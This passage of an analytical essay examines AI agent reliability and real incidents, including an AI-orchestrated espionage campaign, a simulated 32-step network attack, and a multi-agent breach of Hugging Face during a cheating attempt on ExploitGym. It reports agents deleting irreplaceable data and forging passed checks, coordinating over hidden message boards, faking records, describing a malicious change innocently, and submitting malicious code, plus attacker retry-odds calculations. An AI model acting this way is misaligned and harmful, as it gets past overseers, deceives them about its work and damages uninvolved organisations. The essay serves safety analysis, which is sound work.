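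However, the study looked only at failures, so it left out teams that caught a mistake and went on to succeed. It shows that a team can have the evidence and still fail, but not how often agents correct one another. Also, a language model did the annotation.

The best evidence that copies of a model can correct one another is still the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. Each call to the model handled only one move, so it didn't have to read a long record of earlier moves, and the system avoided the problem Sinha and colleagues found.

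The puzzle suits this method in other ways too. Its whole state fits in a short description, there is no opponent, and nothing is hidden or changes between moves. The rules define exactly which moves are illegal, as *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), another study of the same puzzle, explains. An ordinary program can solve it without a language model. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study, treats the experiment as an example of how checks on small subtasks can keep errors from building up. It treats open debate between agents separately, because a debater's message may be persuasive and confidently wrong.

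Voting helped much less in a test by Sinha and colleagues. They took several answers from a Gemma3 model on each turn of the adding task and used the most common one, which improved the results only slightly. Letting the model reason once helped far more while generating about the same amount of text. The answers in each vote were all based on the same record, so an earlier error could affect all of them.

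Using models from different companies may not provide fully independent colleagues, because different models also make the same mistakes. Bradley (2024) found this in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* by comparing models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public collection of test results and 71 on another, and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so adding a second company's model may help less as both improve.

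A newer test shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Part of that gap comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. But at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer that some of the models had given.

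These were mostly exam questions, and agents might share fewer mistakes when they act than when they choose among four tempting answers. If they do share mistakes, this would weaken safety measures as well as agents' plots, since an operator who uses one model to monitor another may find that both miss the same problem.

Checkers also need to be able to find mistakes reliably. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in other agents' runs, and none picked the right step in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run contained a mistake was easier, but the models erred in opposite directions. In software, about two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged contained no mistake, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the runs that did contain one. Fan and colleagues likewise found that models tend to judge steps too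 favourably.

Rahman and colleagues used the labelled runs to train Scout, a small, inexpensive model, to find mistakes. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts at each task, success rose from 82% to 90% on one set of computer-use tasks and from 76% to 78% on software repairs. These gains depend on being able to finish a task several times and keep one result. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the target could use such a checker, but in a live operation, choosing the best attempt would not undo the failed ones.

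### Mistakes that people don't expect

Institutions have had centuries to adapt to human error. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give the examples of casinos, which rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one job for too long, and hospitals, which count surgical instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders argue that such safeguards work because people go wrong in familiar ways. People's mistakes cluster at the edge of what they know and increase when they are tired, and people who are out of their depth often say so.

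Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A manager who sees an employee get the hard parts of a report right can reasonably skip the easy parts, but a manager who did the same with an AI system's report could miss an absurd error. Schneier and Sanders want developers to make AI errors more like human ones, and institutions to adopt new checks. One such check is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would soon lose patience with.

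Schneier and Sanders wrote this in January 2025, and later evidence supports it only in part. Mistakes cluster heavily within an agent's run, and different models often choose the same wrong answer, so the errors are less random than they seem. Neither finding contradicts their point about how errors spread across subjects, though. They also acknowledge that models have some human-like habits. For instance, small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls.

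The argument is strongest for safeguards that depend on human habits. For example, an employee's refusal to take holidays can be a warning sign of fraud, but this check doesn't work for AI agents because they never take holidays. On the other hand, strange mistakes can make a harmful project easier to discover. An AI agent that broke into a company's chat system might rename the administrator's account after a colleague and then wait for a reply, which a human intruder would be very unlikely to do.

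### Damage in runs that passed

The mistakes described so far threatened the agent's own task. Rahman and colleagues also searched all the runs, including those that passed their final test, for actions that did damage. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computing. The agent finished the build, and the run counted as a success.

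The search turned up 65 unsafe actions. They included 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3%. Many happened late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and cleared things away to keep going. Some agents also faked their results, for example by writing placeholder answers or forging a passed check, mostly in open-ended scientific work where no automatic test could expose them.

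Successful runs rarely included an irreversible, destructive action. The two language models used to judge the actions gave different counts, ranging from three to 14 of the audit's roughly 1,150 successful runs (0.3% to 1.2%). A company whose agents completed 10,000 such tasks a day, with the same access and behavior, could expect about 25 to 120 of these incidents daily.

Nobody planned any of this harm, and the usual measures of reliability miss much of it. Of the unsafe actions, 54% were labeled as correct steps, and a simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77%. An agent could get better at repairing the mistakes that stop it from finishing and still delete the experiment, because deleting it allowed the agent to finish.

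## Attacks and security breaches carried out by unreliable AI agents

Agents that make mistakes like these have already broken into real organisations' computers. People corrected the agents' mistakes in some cases. In the largest case, other agents corrected them but missed the most important one.

### An espionage campaign with human checkers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude coding agent for espionage, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group got into 10% to 20% of its targets.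 Anthropic doesn't say how often the group tried each one, so the success rate per attempt is unknown.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If ten minutes of review is enough for four hours of work, one person could supervise about 24 such jobs at once.

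Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how many claims were false, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its report.

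The attackers reviewed and approved Claude's work before the steps where a mistake would have hurt them most. A false entry in a list of possible weaknesses wastes an hour, but a failed login at a government agency may set off an alarm. These reviews could keep many of Claude's errors from ruining the operation, while the attackers did only 10% to 20% of the work themselves. This is a real example of the second route to harm, in which people use an unreliable agent and correct it as they go.

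The attackers had persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that individually looked harmless. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. By then the attackers had stolen data and had apparently given other teams their access to some networks, which closing the accounts would not undo.

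Anthropic, which supplied the tool, exposed the project. A group that ran a model on its own machines would not risk being exposed by its supplier. All the figures come from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in six of ten.

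Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the first result (three successes in ten) and 26% to 88% for the second (six in ten), so the newer version may not be any better. If every step carries the same risk, the first result implies an uncorrected error rate of 3.7% per step, and the second implies 1.6%. Each step is a stage of the attack that may take many actions, so the error rate per action is presumably much lower.

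How such rates affect an attacker depends on what happens after a failure. The table applies the retry and exposure formulas to both results, assuming independent attempts.

| What a failure leads to | At 3 in 10 | At 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure ends the project | 30% | 60% |
| Half of failures end the project, with no limit on attempts | 46% | 75% |
| Nobody notices failures, and the attacker tries three times | 66% | 94% |

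An attacker who can fail without being noticed has little need for a more reliable agent, since three attempts at the April success rate are slightly more likely to produce at least one success than a single attempt at the May rate. If each failure alerts the victim, the attacker's chance of success against that victim is limited to the agent's single-attempt rate. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can move on to another. At the April rate, attacking 30 similar targets would produce nine successes on average.

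Longer chains of steps are much harder to complete. An agent that finishes 32 steps 60% of the time would finish 320 steps only 0.6% of the time if its error rate stayed the same. It would need about 115 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and over that many attempts even a small risk of detection per failure would probably get it caught.

### How 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

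In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no one had told them to. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to use one particular flaw to obtain a secret string of characters, which proves that it got in. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet.

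Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that every agent fetched software from the same internal store, and began leaving messages for one another there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The report is based on six days that three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent examining the records at OpenAI.

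On 10 July one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found out how to read files on one of the company's servers, and that afternoon a different agent ran its own commands there. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

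OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took passwords and keys for its systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private data. One agent proposed a change to the company's own code, but the change never took effect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. If they had, the harm could have spread to many other organisations.

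The sources differ on what the agents were after. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which treats the whole intrusion as an agent's attempt to cheat on the test using solutions it expected to find there. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or records of other runs, so most showed an interest in both.

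An AI model did that classification, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. They had to leave much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because many of the runs were millions of tokens long. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. The finer details of the breach are therefore less certain than the main events.

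### A mistake that the whole group shared

Within four hours, the agents had worked out how OpenAI generated the secret strings and could calculate the right answer to any task, according to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026). They didn't need Hugging Face, because they could have submitted those answers.

They held back because they believed the scoring system would read the record of each run and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym. Hundreds of agents worked for several days to defeat this check, and the attack was part of that work, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

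Agents passed on this belief along with their useful discoveries. The board's founder gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and warned it that the scoring was strict. The newcomer, which had far more computing time left, then organised hundreds of other agents to get round the imaginary check. Agents also had the unfounded idea that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test itself, but those assigned to look for a connection found none.

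Most of the other mistakes were more ordinary. Agents set up automatic signals to detect when the scoring program ran, then set them off by accident and apologised to the other agents. They wrongly predicted when their machines would restart. One agent posted under another's name by mistake. Another announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Nearly a quarter of the compressed files that the investigators identified on the board were corrupted or incomplete.

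### What numbers made up for

A mistake that ended one agent's run seldom hurt the group. Once, an agent volunteered to crash its own machine to see whether it would restart, and it never did. Within about ten minutes, the other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Agents in the group that had little computing time left, or thought they had already ruined their chances of success, regularly agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find volunteers, and some recruiters applied considerable pressure. Human conspirators would find it much harder to get such sacrifices from one another, especially for a small gain in knowledge.

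Having many agents also helped the group find things, for the same reason that repeated attempts help. Only one agent had to come across the exposed logins, and only one had to discover how to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Both posted their results, so hundreds of others could build on them. Agents also corrected some of one another's factual errors. After several agents reported cases that contradicted an early theory about why machines restarted, the group abandoned it.

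But having many agents did not correct the mistaken belief about the scoring. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper, and the board gave newcomers the group's conclusions before they could form their own. Voting can't remove errors that are correlated in this way. By the end of the period the investigators studied, the agents had found no general way past the check they imagined.

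Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. They admit they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. Nobody gave a single agent the same problem for comparison.

The agents also failed to restrain one another, whereas each extra accomplice in a human plot adds a risk that someone will report it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another refrained from shutting down the company's machines but kept using the stolen access.

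### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged a combination of suspicious signals. The company shut the attackers out on 13 July and published its account three days later, still without knowing who they were. The attack had taken place largely over a weekend, and the company said it had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

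Hugging Face then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm went off about agents misusing OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies did not realise until 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident.

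OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account includes these:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, but decided that they didn't need to stop it.
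- On 4 July agents overloaded the software store and it stopped working. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, repaired the weakness and wiped the store.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July after closing one way in, but the agents found another and were using a new message board the next day. Wiping the store had deleted the messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier board was in use, and the model had learned to look for such channels. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood the board's significance.

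This resembles the SEC's failure with Madoff, where people who saw part of the evidence did not follow it up, although Madoff tried to avoid attention and the agents kept attracting it. Having so many agents made up for many of their errors, but it also caused the overload that led to the July investigation. The agents then lost access for only a few days, because OpenAI treated what it found as a fault to repair rather than a project to stop.

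### A maintainer who refused

Sometimes a person with no connection to a test stops an agent. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on 122 runs in which agents could reach the live internet. In ten of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions there. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

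The 19 actions occurred in just ten of the 122 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18. Something about those ten runs, such as the task or an early decision by the agent, probably made further violations more likely. Agents' ordinary mistakes cluster in the same way.

The maintainer protected strangers by checking the agent's code and rejecting it, much as a co-pilot checks a captain's decisions, and the agent's ability to recover from its own errors made no difference. This protection depends on someone reviewing the code before it takes effect. At Hugging Face, the agents got in through a system that processed uploaded data automatically, so no one had the chance to reject it. An agent that sends its code to many projects needs only one careless maintainer. If each maintainer independently caught 95% of malicious changes, an agent that tried 14 projects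 would have about an even chance of getting at least one change accepted.

### Short attacks with weak safeguards

These events support the sceptic in several ways. None required an agent to hide a project for years, or even to carry out a plan for months. People approved the key steps of the espionage campaign. The breach of Hugging Face lasted about three days from the discovery of the logins to the lockout. It began in a test where OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in its products.

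OpenAI later ran its own experiments to measure how much those safeguards might have helped. In preliminary tests, giving a model the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products reduced its tendency to attack outside systems, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents could not have kept up a busy message board, but they might still have been dangerous, since two agents made the discoveries that opened Hugging Face's servers.

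The agents did not appear to be trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but it also means the breach shows what they did while pursuing a test score, not while trying to cause as much harm as possible.

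The argument against the sceptic is that the agents' errors did very little to protect the victim. The agents misunderstood their own situation, lost files and crashed machines, but still gained control of a technology company's servers in half a day. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot". It ended partly through luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven of the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect something outside the agents' control shut them down. Most of the activity was over before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

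How well such agents could hide is harder to judge. They used unauthorised message boards on and off from mid-May until 20 July, but anyone who read their messages or written reasoning could have seen this. They did try to hide their cheating from the automatic scoring. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the records it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI and the investigators are referring to different logs.

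At least one agent also tried to mislead people by giving its proposed change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys the earlier group had left behind and used them to take control of OpenAI's software store again. A project can therefore continue after its original members have gone, even if none of them planned that far ahead.

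The known attacks are a biased sample, like the famous conquests and the caught fraudsters. The public hears only about attacks that someone detected and chose to disclose, so they can't show how often agents succeed. The Institute counted every attempt in its simulated attack, but it didn't test whether an agent could stay hidden from people searching for it.
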